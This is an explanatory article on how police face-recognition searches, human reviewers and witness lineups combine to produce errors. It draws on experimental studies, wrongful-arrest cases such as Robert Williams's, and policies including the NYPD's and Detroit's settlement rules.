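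Agreement between two algorithms can be weak evidence that they found the right person, though a detective may see it as confirmation. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of the face recognition program AdaFace that differed only in their random starting values. They then searched a gallery of about 13,000 for people who were not in it. On clear photographs, any two copies ranked the same wrong person first about 35% of the time. Ten copies produced only about four different names on average.

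### Replacing the threshold with agreement

Pangelinan and colleagues nevertheless propose replacing the threshold with agreement between programs. An operator who accepts a candidate from any of ten searches increases the risk of error. Under their much stricter rule, "1-consistency", the system accepts a candidate only if all ten programs rank the same person first, and otherwise treats the suspect as absent from the gallery. The rule ignores the scores, so nobody has to guess in advance how much a poor picture will lower them.

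They tested the rule on mugshots from the MORPH collection, using all 36 combinations of nine galleries and four levels of image quality. For the worst level, they shrank each probe image to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged it again, which left about five pixels between the eyes. They compared the rule with a fixed threshold, set once on clear photographs, and with an ideal threshold, reset for each combination using the correct answers. No police force could set the ideal threshold, because it would have to know which suspects were in the gallery.

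| Rule, on the worst images | Suspects in the gallery whom it accepts | Of those, the right person named | Absent suspects whom it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten programs agree | 28–46% | 97–99% | 2–3% |
| Ideal threshold | 63–72% | 66–84% | 28–38% |
| Fixed threshold | 1–2% | 100% | 0% |

The fixed threshold rejected almost everybody, which supports the British forces' complaint. A threshold that works well on sharp photographs can discard nearly every correct match on bad ones. Using agreement instead kept about a third of those correct matches and rarely accepted an absent suspect.

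The comparison with the ideal threshold has two weaknesses. First, Pangelinan and colleagues set that threshold to make its two error rates equal, so it produced far more false matches for absent suspects than the agreement rule did. A stricter threshold would also have reduced false matches, but they do not report how many suspects it would have found at the same 2–3% false-match rate. Second, each threshold used scores from only one program, while the agreement rule used ten. Averaging the ten programs' scores before applying a threshold would have been a fairer test.

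On clear photographs, the agreement rule did worse than an ideal threshold. When the suspect was absent, the rule still accepted a match 6–8% of the time, because all ten programs sometimes picked the same lookalike. The threshold did so at most 0.5% of the time. An agency might therefore want to use the agreement rule only for poor photographs, but it would need a reliable way to identify them.

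The poor-quality pictures in the experiment were also artificial. The researchers made them by either blurring evenly lit frontal mugshots or reducing their resolution, whereas a street camera image may have both faults as well as a turned head, a shadow and a hat. All the photographs showed Black men, so the results can't show whether the rule treats different groups equally. Programs with different designs or training data might agree less often on the wrong person, but also less often on the right one. The largest gallery held about 52,000 images, and a database of 19 million would contain many more lookalikes for the ten programs to agree on.

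## Do human reviewers and witnesses catch the errors?

A low threshold, a long candidate list or an edited photograph does little harm if the reviewer rejects the incorrect matches. Police rely heavily on this review. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidance from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, an organisation of big-city police chiefs, which calls human review "arguably the most important" step. But psychologists' measurements show that people who easily recognise their friends are often poor at comparing photographs of strangers.

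### Picking a face from the list

The experiment closest to a police search took place at the Australian Passport Office, where staff check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), an older Cognitec program searched more than a million passport photographs and returned a list of the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, taken on average about six years before for children and teenagers and nearly ten years before for adults. Each participant judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds per list to pick the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

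| Participants | Number | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, but would have identified no one. Individual passport officers ranged from 20% to 85% correct. Accuracy did not rise with years of employment, although the staff normally checked about 60 lists a day and some had worked there for decades.

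The time limit does not explain these results. In a separate experiment without one, 36 students judged only 45% of the lists for adults correctly, and did worse with teenagers and children. The photographs were also better than most police images, since they had to meet passport standards.

The seven examiners missed the right face about as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to pick a wrong one. When the applicant was absent from the list, they correctly rejected it about 25 percentage points more often than the untrained group. This is the more valuable skill for police work, because picking the wrong face can make an innocent person a suspect. However, seven people are a small sample, and they still got nearly a third of the lists wrong.

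Longer candidate lists make the reviewer's task harder. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that both experienced and inexperienced reviewers raised more false alarms, found fewer of the right people and felt less confident with 100 candidates than with shorter lists. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who had not found a match early seemed to start guessing. The usual argument for a long list, that it gives the reviewer more chances to find the suspect, holds only if the reviewer can still recognise the suspect among so many faces.

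Better software can also make review harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Eden Clothier and colleagues compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, examiners picked the right person less often when that person was present and correctly rejected the list less often when the person was absent. Newer algorithms fill the list with people who look like the suspect, while older ones might include a few obviously wrong faces that a reviewer can quickly rule out.

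A newer program still puts the right person on the list more often when the suspect is in the gallery, and this benefit may outweigh the reviewer's extra mistakes. When the suspect is absent, there is no such benefit, and the reviewer gets more convincing wrong candidates unless a threshold removes them.

### When the reviewer can barely see the face

Merino and colleagues asked 100 people to compare sharp mugshots with reduced-resolution ones. They used 320 pairs, all of Black or white men, and measured resolution by the number of pixels between the pupils. Participants were right 50.7% of the time at ten pixels, about the same as guessing, and only 35.9% of the time at five. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, which may explain why accuracy fell below chance.

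Reviewers' confidence fell much less, to 77% at ten pixels and 70.7% at five. A police supervisor who judged these answers by the reviewer's confidence would have trusted many wrong ones.

Experts also lose accuracy when images are poor. In a 2015 experiment by Norell and colleagues, cited by Merino and colleagues, the 17 forensic experts who took part were 94–99% accurate on the best surveillance images and 45–54% accurate on the worst.

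This limits how much human review can add to recent software improvements. The ten copies of AdaFace described earlier sometimes agreed on the right person from images with about five pixels between the eyes. An untrained reviewer given such an image has little basis for confirming or rejecting the match.

### How the software's verdict changes the reviewer's

A police reviewer usually knows what the software found before comparing two faces, because the candidate is on the screen for its high ranking and often has a score beside it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether such information affects how people judge whether two faces match. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces on paper, half of which showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw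 a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. The researchers had assigned the labels themselves, so that each pair was labelled "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others.

They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of same-person pairs that volunteers called the same, F is the share of different-person pairs that they called the same, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then:

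sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means that the volunteer needs less resemblance before calling two faces the same.

| Label on the pair | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs that showed different people when the label said "same person", and 17% when it said "different people". The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called two faces a match. The labels did not seem to distract them from the faces, because their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not change by more than chance could explain.

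The effect is moderate, and the difference between a "same" label and no label could be due to chance. But labels attributed to a human influenced volunteers almost exactly as much as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. So if the investigating officer in the two-stage British check knows what the operator decided, the second opinion is not fully independent of the first.

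Telling people to disregard the software may not stop them from relying on it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (October 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed on-screen labels that researchers had told them to ignore. The 2025 experiment found that people rely on the algorithm more when they are in a hurry. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm also had more influence when the faces were masked. Blur is a different problem from a mask, but both give the reviewer less information, so reviewers may defer to the software most on the pictures that most need a careful check.

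*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people matched faces more accurately with an algorithm's help than alone, but less accurately than the algorithm did by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions. They also often let its errors stand, even when it was set up to err only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help.

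These experiments mostly used single pairs. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) came closer to a police search. Psychologists at Towson University in Maryland showed 149 people recruited online a surveillance picture from a real investigation alongside three candidate matches. The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online and presumed innocent, so the right answer was "none of them".

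In one task, each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, assigned at random. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as most similar to the culprit, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, and the one with 84 as least similar, at 3.20. In a second task, the researchers randomly assigned biographical notes to the candidates. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Participants thought the supposed repeat offender looked most like the culprit and picked that person most often.

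Being in prison is relevant to whether somebody committed a robbery, but not to whether two faces look alike. A reviewer who lets such facts affect the face comparison may later present the resemblance as separate evidence, which counts the same criminal record twice.

The overall error rate is as worrying as the bias. In the task with scores, 110 of 149 participants (74%) picked one of the three innocent people, and in the task with biographies, 84 of 148 (57%) did. These were amateurs with nothing at stake, and only 21 passed the attention check at the end, but the analysis included the others too. Inattentive participants might have chosen more randomly than real reviewers would, but they would also have been less likely to notice the scores and notes, so the bias could be stronger among people who read the screen carefully.

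### Putting the software's best wrong match in a lineup

After a reviewer forwards a candidate, American police often show a witness the candidate's photograph alongside photographs of five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, that identification may lead directly to an arrest, and in several known wrongful arrests it appears to have been the only evidence besides the search.

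Argueta and colleagues tested whether witnesses catch the software's mistakes. They chose eight Black men from the MORPH mugshot collection as mock culprits and used ArcFace to search for each one in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs of Black men. They excluded the culprit's own photographs and took the highest-ranked remaining face, which a search without a threshold would rank first if the culprit were not in the gallery.

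The "witnesses" were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. To learn a culprit's face, each student studied one photograph and then sorted eight others into two piles, four of the culprit and four of other men. They could not continue until the piles were correct, which usually took one to five minutes. After a short break, they saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits, which produced 622 lineups.

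Each culprit had the same fillers whichever gallery supplied the suspect. These were the images ranked 21st to 25th in the 5,000-image gallery, so they resembled the culprit somewhat but were not the closest matches.

| Suspect in the lineup | Lineups | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Average for each filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 30.4% |
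| Best wrong match from 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| Best wrong match from 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| Best wrong match from 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

With the two smaller galleries, students picked the innocent suspect only slightly more often than an average filler. With the largest, they picked him in a fifth of lineups, about 2.4 times as often as an average filler. Mistakenly picking a filler does not normally lead to an arrest, because police know that the filler is innocent, but they don't know this about the suspect.

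The similarity scores suggest the cause. As the gallery grew from 500 photographs to 5,000 and then 24,000, the average cosine similarity between the culprit and the best wrong match rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then 0.41, while the suspects' resemblance to the fillers hardly changed. A larger gallery therefore supplied an innocent man who looked more like the culprit than the fillers did, and the students responded to that resemblance.

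Larger galleries may also make mistaken witnesses more confident, as Argueta and colleagues conclude, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the result about choices. Among students who chose somebody, average confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was 5.80 with the smallest gallery, 5.44 with the middle one and 6.18 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant, and the averages include students who chose fillers. When the culprit was present, average confidence was 7.46, so a witness's confidence carried some information.

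The main result also has weaknesses. There was no increase between galleries of 500 and 5,000 images, and the rise at 24,000 is based on 21 wrong choices and six lookalikes, so one unusually close lookalike could account for many of those choices. The experiment also ran in two phases, and the second replaced two of the culprits. The 24,000-image lineups appeared only in the second phase, while the figures for the smaller galleries combine both. Students in the 24,000 group chose fillers more often too, which might mean that the new culprits were harder to remember or that these students were readier to choose somebody. Neither possibility easily explains why the suspect's lead over the average filler nearly doubled, but a comparison within the second phase would be cleaner.

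Police galleries can contain tens of millions of photographs, and Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably larger there. Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes, which supports their expectation, but three data points, two of them almost equal, are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Poor search images could weaken it. The researchers searched with a clear mugshot, so the best wrong match resembled the culprit. The best match to a blurred frame may resemble the blurred image but not the culprit. A witness who saw the culprit in person might therefore reject it, but a witness who knows the culprit only from the same footage has no such advantage.

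Choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does would make the lineup fairer to an innocent suspect. It would also make the real culprit harder to pick out, and 45% of the students failed to identify the culprit even when the fillers were a weaker match. American Psychological Association guidelines recommend that police have evidence against somebody before putting them in a lineup. It is disputed whether a facial recognition match is enough, because a match means only that the person looks like the culprit, and the lineup then tests that same resemblance.

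### Why three checks are not three independent checks

The error rates of the software, the reviewer and the witness could be multiplied if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, a reviewer who would mistake only one random man in 1,000 for the suspect would catch 999 of every 1,000 false matches.

But the software does not pick men at random. In a gallery of a million men, 1,000 would look enough like the suspect to fool this reviewer, and the software searches for exactly such people. A reviewer who rejects 99.9% of strangers could accept a large share of the ones on a candidate list. The correct calculation for an innocent person in the gallery is:

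P(all three fail) = P(software returns the person) × P(reviewer accepts, given that) × P(witness agrees, given both)

The second and third probabilities may be far higher than the reviewer's and witness's error rates with ordinary strangers.

White and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that people make more mistakes when software selects the candidates. Participants made mistakes in more than half of cases, compared with about 30% in an earlier study by Bruce and colleagues, in which humans had selected the ten faces from a much smaller collection. The age of the photographs explains some of the difference, but not why White's participants did so badly when the applicant was absent and there was no old photograph to recognise. White and colleagues attribute this to how closely the software's candidates resembled the applicant.

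Argueta and colleagues argue that having a trained examiner review the search results before the lineup would not remove the effect they found, because all the top candidates from a large gallery look more like the culprit. They did not test this, and an examiner would surely reject some of those candidates. But an examiner who accepts one will probably choose the closest lookalike, who is also the person the witness is most likely to mistake for the culprit.

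Human reviewers' mistakes only partly overlap with the software's. People and software may use different details of a face, and a reviewer can notice a scar or an impossible age difference that the software has given little weight. Experiments with specialists show that combining human and software judgements can improve accuracy a great deal, which would not happen if both made identical mistakes.

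### What specialists can do

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups of people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The groups were forensic examiners, who prepare detailed comparisons for court; facial reviewers, who make faster decisions that can generate leads; super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural ability to recognise faces; fingerprint examiners, who served as a comparison group; and students. The students took the test in one session, while the other groups had three months to finish.

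Participants rated each pair from −3, strong support for different people, to +3, strong support for the same person. The researchers scored participants by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Twelve pairs of one kind and eight of the other give 96 comparisons. An AUC of 0.93 means about seven of these were in the wrong order, and 0.68 means about 31 were.

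| Who judged | Number | Median AUC alone | Median AUC after averaging several people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.00 (four people) |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 (ten people) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.00 (three people) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 (ten people) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 (ten people) |

The algorithms' scores rose from 0.68 for a 2015 algorithm to 0.96 for the best 2017 one. Averaging the latter's ratings with a single examiner's gave a median score of 1.00, better than two examiners together. Examiners also seldom made the most dangerous mistake, giving the top rating to fewer than 1% of the pairs that showed different people.

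This is strong evidence for human review, and the best available. A police force that used several examiners could expect far fewer errors than the passport experiment suggests. However, the test used nearly frontal photographs from a good camera, and each person judged pairs rather than a long list. Some specialists in every group also scored below the median student, so a job title does not guarantee skill.

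The gains from combining judgements also depend on those judgements being independent, and in ordinary review they are not. Phillips and colleagues' participants rated the pairs without seeing the algorithm's score or one another's answers, and the researchers averaged the ratings afterwards. A police reviewer sees candidates the software has already chosen, often with their scores, so the reviewer's judgement already includes some of the software's error before anyone combines the two.

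Later studies support the case for specialists. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognisers got 76% of passport candidate lists right, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. Even the super-recognisers got about one list in four wrong, and their lead over the examiners could be chance. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs in which one face wore a mask, and both did better than the comparison groups.

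### Do police reviewers have these skills?

In the United States, many agencies do not require facial recognition users to train in the technology, and few users have done so, according to a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, cited in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The British assurance that reviewers are trained does not establish that they catch errors, because the Australian passport staff also had some training and did no better than students.

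It is also unclear how much training helps. White and colleagues note that nobody had validated the existing training guidelines for facial comparison, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy. Their examiners may have been good because of training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability. If ability matters most, testing applicants would help more than training existing staff. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that police super-recognisers showed superior ability on demanding tests, including the passport candidate lists, so a force could use such tests to recruit reviewers.

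Some procedures add a second reviewer. Slides published by Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, list verification by a second human reviewer as the last step in producing an investigative lead. Phillips and colleagues' results suggest that this could help a good deal if the second reviewer did not know the first one's answer. Forensic laboratories commonly have several examiners discuss a comparison, but Merino and colleagues found no evidence that agencies combine separate judgements the way that worked so well in experiments.

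A police force could measure its own reviewers' accuracy at little cost. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into passport officers' ordinary lists to see how many the officers found. Police could do the same, and could also insert lists in which every face is wrong to count how often reviewers put forward an innocent person as a match.

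## What have wrongful arrests shown, and what rules on inputs have followed?

Even if the software, the reviewer and the witness all make the same mistake, police can still catch it by checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime. In a wrongful arrest, nobody made that check in time, or police disregarded the result. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Lawsuits and press investigations have revealed enough about some of the American cases to trace the error from the picture to the arrest.

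### The ninth face of 243

In October 2018 a man in a red baseball cap stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security contractor gave the shop's video to the police, and in March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a blurred still from the video to search the state's photo gallery. The software returned 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb.

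Eight photographs scored higher than Williams's. He became a suspect because a person picked him from a long list. In a test that counted only the top-ranked face, he would not have been the result.

The examiner's report warned that the match was an investigative lead and not probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest. Detroit detectives then showed a lineup of six photographs, including the licence photograph, to an employee of the security contractor, who picked Williams. The employee had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the video. The lineup therefore repeated the examiner's comparison, with the same poor picture and a less experienced reviewer.

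Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and detained him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Before the arrest, a detective could have visited him to make the same comparison, or asked where he was on the day of the theft.

### When the victim agrees with the software

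In two other cases the person who viewed the lineup had met the suspect. In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that an armed robber had taken his car. A petrol station camera filmed a woman who returned the man's phone, and a search with that footage led to a 2015 police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. According to Woodruff's lawsuit, police put that photograph in the lineup even though they could have used a much newer one from her driving licence. The victim picked her.

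Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February. She argued in her lawsuit that neither the victim's account nor the footage suggested that the suspect was heavily pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March.

The second case began in Manhattan in February 2025, when a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. *The New York Times* reported that the NYPD searched with a grainy still from a security camera and that the software returned six candidates. An examiner chose Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert Williams. The woman picked his photograph from a lineup and said she was confident.

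She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed 160 pounds, but Williams is 6 feet 2 and weighed 230. The lineup showed only faces, so she couldn't see the differences in height and weight, the details most likely to make her hesitate. The detectives had her description and his measurements, yet they arrested him in April. Phone location data later placed him about 12 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

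Both victims may have made the kind of honest mistake seen in the lineup experiments. A detective who knows those results has reason to treat the witness's choice as weaker support for the match than usual.

### When the match outweighs the alibi

In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police suspected Robert Dillon (CBS News calls him Richard) of trying to "lure a child" away from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News, the match between his photograph and an image of the suspect was the key evidence police used against his alibi.

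Police rejected Dillon's alibi because of the match, when they should have treated the alibi as a reason to question it. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he became a plaintiff in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed against the police department and others. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blamed local police for treating candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them independently. The practice in the area goes back years. Clare Garvie's 2019 report on New York's searches described an earlier drug case in which Jacksonville sheriff's officers arrested a man after a search, with no corroboration except their own look at the photograph.

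Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. A facial recognition search had pointed to her, and a detective judged that her photographs looked like the suspect. Her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time. Fargo now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a facial recognition match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

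The same article reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence, for relying on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

### Was the picture at fault?

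| Person arrested | Probe image | What police relied on besides the search | What pointed the other way | Was the probe at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Blurred still from a shop camera | Choice by somebody who had seen only the video | His appearance in person | Probably in part |
| Porcha Woodruff | Petrol station footage | The victim's choice from a lineup | Late pregnancy | Not shown, but the gallery photograph was eight years old |
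| Trevis Williams | Grainy still from a security camera | The victim's choice from a lineup | Height, weight and phone location | Probably in part |
| Robert Dillon | Image of the suspect, quality unknown | The match was the key evidence | He was 300 miles away | Unknown |
| Angela Lipps | Image of the suspect, quality unknown | A detective's comparison of photographs | Bank records | Unknown |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Unknown | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | He was not at the bank | Unknown |

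Even for the two blurred stills, the evidence supports only the conclusion that blur probably contributed to the error. To establish that blur caused it, someone would have to repeat the search with a clear photograph of the real culprit and see whether the innocent person still appeared on the list. If the culprit was not in the gallery, a clear photograph might have returned the same innocent person or another one.

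None of the six is known to have started with a sketch, a celebrity's photograph or a pasted mouth. Such searches may be rarer than searches with camera footage, or they may produce fewer matches that a reviewer is willing to forward. They may also have led to wrongful arrests that nobody traced back to the picture. Garvie found that defence lawyers generally received no information about edited or substituted probes, so a defendant whose arrest began with a photograph of somebody else would have had little chance of finding out.

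A rule on image quality might have stopped the searches that led to Robert Williams and Trevis Williams. It would not have helped Woodruff if the petrol station footage was clear. But police could have found evidence against the match before the arrest in every case, and in most with a few phone calls or a visit.

That comparison favours rules on corroboration over rules on pictures, but it exaggerates the difference because the cases that become known tend to be those in which the person had an alibi. Suppose police wrongly arrest 50 people after a search, and ten of them can prove they were somewhere else. If only those ten cases come to light, every known case will include an alibi that police ignored. The other 40, who were perhaps at home alone, had no alibi for a detective to find, so only a better search or a more careful review could have protected them.

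### Why nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many people police arrested after a match and how many of those arrests were wrongful. Most agencies have not published the total, and the dozen or so known wrongful arrests are a minimum. Garvie found that many agencies did not closely track how many searches they ran or whether the searches led to arrests.

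New York is a partial exception. For October 2011 to April 2017, the NYPD's records divide the outcomes as follows:

2,878 arrested + 549 otherwise identified + 385 pending + 5 misidentified = 3,817

One note in Garvie's report gives 3,817 as the number of "possible matches", and another gives it as the number of searches the department ran. The first must be right, because the four categories add up to 3,817 and none of them covers searches that found nobody. Some searches did find nobody, including the one with the pharmacy footage that led detectives to Woody Harrelson, so the department must have run more than 3,817 searches, perhaps many more.

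The five misidentifications are 0.13% of the possible matches that examiners passed on. This rate doesn't measure how often a search put an innocent person on the candidate list, since reviewers had already discarded most of those people. In 2020, James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, informally estimated that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The two figures could both be true of the same system, because Craig's describes the software's raw output and the 0.13% describes what remains after review.

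Even as a rate for reviewed matches, 0.13% is a minimum. If all 385 pending cases had turned out to be wrong, the rate would have been 10.2%. The department also counted everybody it arrested as identified, although an arrest does not prove that the police have the right person. Under that method, Trevis Williams would have been counted as correctly identified when he was arrested, and somebody would have had to correct the count after prosecutors dropped the case.

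Several things can prevent that correction. Prosecutors may drop a weak case without deciding who committed the crime. An innocent person accused of a minor theft may plead guilty to avoid a long wait in jail. And a defendant who does not know about the search has no reason to challenge it. In Pinellas County, Florida, the public defender's office had received no information about facial recognition from prosecutors in 15 years, although the sheriff's office ran one of the country's largest systems.

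British figures are no better for this purpose. Police forces in England and Wales had no reported wrongful arrests from facial recognition when APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee them, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". A parliamentary briefing reproduced by Russell Webster, a criminal justice website, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026, within two months of that statement. South Wales Police, quoted by Computer Weekly, maintain that their use of facial recognition has never led to a wrongful arrest.

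Live facial recognition can produce better records of accuracy than retrospective searches. When a street camera raises an alert, officers stop the person and can usually establish who it is within minutes. The Metropolitan Police could therefore report that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. After a retrospective search, weeks may pass before anybody meets the candidate, and if the police drop the lead, nobody may ever find out whether it was right. CaraComp reports that inspectors also found British police do not always log their searches, so the number of searches may be incomplete too.

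### Garvie's proposals of 2019

When Garvie published her report, she found no rules on which pictures American police could submit. She proposed minimum requirements, several of which concern the picture itself. Under her proposal, police would stop searching with photos of celebrities who resemble the suspect, and would submit sketches only to systems designed for sketches. They would also set minimum standards for the number of pixels and the visible share of the face, and discard a picture that falls short instead of adding someone else's eyes or mouth.

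Other proposals would let people detect a bad input afterwards. The operator would document every edit and keep every version of the picture. The reviewer would compare candidates only with the original, not even colour-corrected. Two analysts would have to choose the same candidate independently before the police received a lead. The defence would get the original picture, the edits, the candidate list and the defendant's place on it. In Robert Williams's case, a lawyer would have seen immediately from his place on the list that eight photographs had scored higher than his.

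Garvie also wanted clear instructions on what counts as corroboration. Besides the identification, an investigator would need a concrete link between the suspect and the crime, such as a shared address. Police would always have to use a photo lineup and could not tell the witness that software had selected somebody. She had found that NYPD officers texted a witness a single photograph with the words "Is this the guy…?" and arrested the man when the witness said yes.

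A proper lineup is better than that text message, but witnesses picked Woodruff and Trevis Williams from lineups. Garvie's requirement for a concrete link would probably have done more to prevent those two arrests than the one for a proper lineup.

### What New York now allows

The NYPD's *Facial Recognition: Impact and Use Policy* (2026), revised in February, is stricter about editing pictures than the department's earlier practice. Operators may crop or rotate a picture or correct its brightness "for clarity purposes". According to the policy, they never make a material change that would affect "biometric identifiers". As written, this rules out pasted eyes and lips, mirrored half-faces, blends of two people and a chin made with the clone stamp.

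The policy is less clear about 3D software. "Rotating" could mean straightening a tilted picture or turning a head that faces sideways, which requires the software to estimate the hidden cheek. The ban on changes to biometric identifiers should rule out the second meaning, but the policy does not mention the technique, which New York detectives used for years. It does not mention AI restoration either, though the same ban should cover a tool that redraws the face.

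The policy also does not mention sketches or lookalikes. It defines the probe as an image depicting the face of the unknown person, which rules out a photograph of Woody Harrelson. A sketch arguably depicts that person's face, but the policy elsewhere refers to a video or photo that contains the face, which suggests that drawings are excluded. Because three senior officials may approve uses that the policy does not address, an explicit ban would be safer than a definition.

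The rule sets no minimum number of pixels or visible share of the face. The examiner decides whether the quality is suitable and, if it is not, invites the detective to send more pictures. This discretion is useful because automatic quality scores are unreliable, but it also means that two examiners may treat the same grainy still differently without either breaking the rule.

After the search, an examiner compares each candidate with the probe and chooses one, colleagues review that choice, and a supervisor gives final approval. The colleagues start from the examiner's choice, so they do not make the independent second choice that Garvie proposed. The report in the case file contains the probe and a warning that the match is not probable cause. The policy does not require it to include the other candidates, the chosen candidate's rank or the number of searches the examiner tried. Under the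 normal disclosure rules, prosecutors must pass on what they receive. This is an improvement on what Garvie found in 2019, but prosecutors cannot disclose a failed search that nobody recorded.

The NYPD also states in the policy that it has never arrested anybody "solely" because of facial recognition. That may be literally true of Trevis Williams, because a witness picked him from a photo lineup before the arrest. The claim is less reassuring because the witness saw his photograph only as a result of the facial recognition search. The policy requires "other corroborating evidence" before an arrest but does not specify whether a lineup that results from the search is enough.

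### Rules on what happens after the search

In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. Detectives must have independent, reliable evidence linking someone matched by facial recognition to the crime before putting them in a lineup. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

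Under these rules, neither Williams's photograph nor Woodruff's could have gone into a lineup without further evidence. This requirement will also block some correct leads. If a camera filmed a robbery and the police have no fingerprint, phone record or tip, they cannot show the culprit's photograph to a witness who could have recognised it. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how many of the candidates who reach that stage are innocent, and nobody has that figure. But it does make police look for the kind of evidence that was missing in these cases, and it works even when the search picture is clear.

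In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky reached a similar conclusion about arrests. Kilmer, the detective in the Osorio case, had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. Meredith also held that Kilmer could not, at this stage, rely on qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights.

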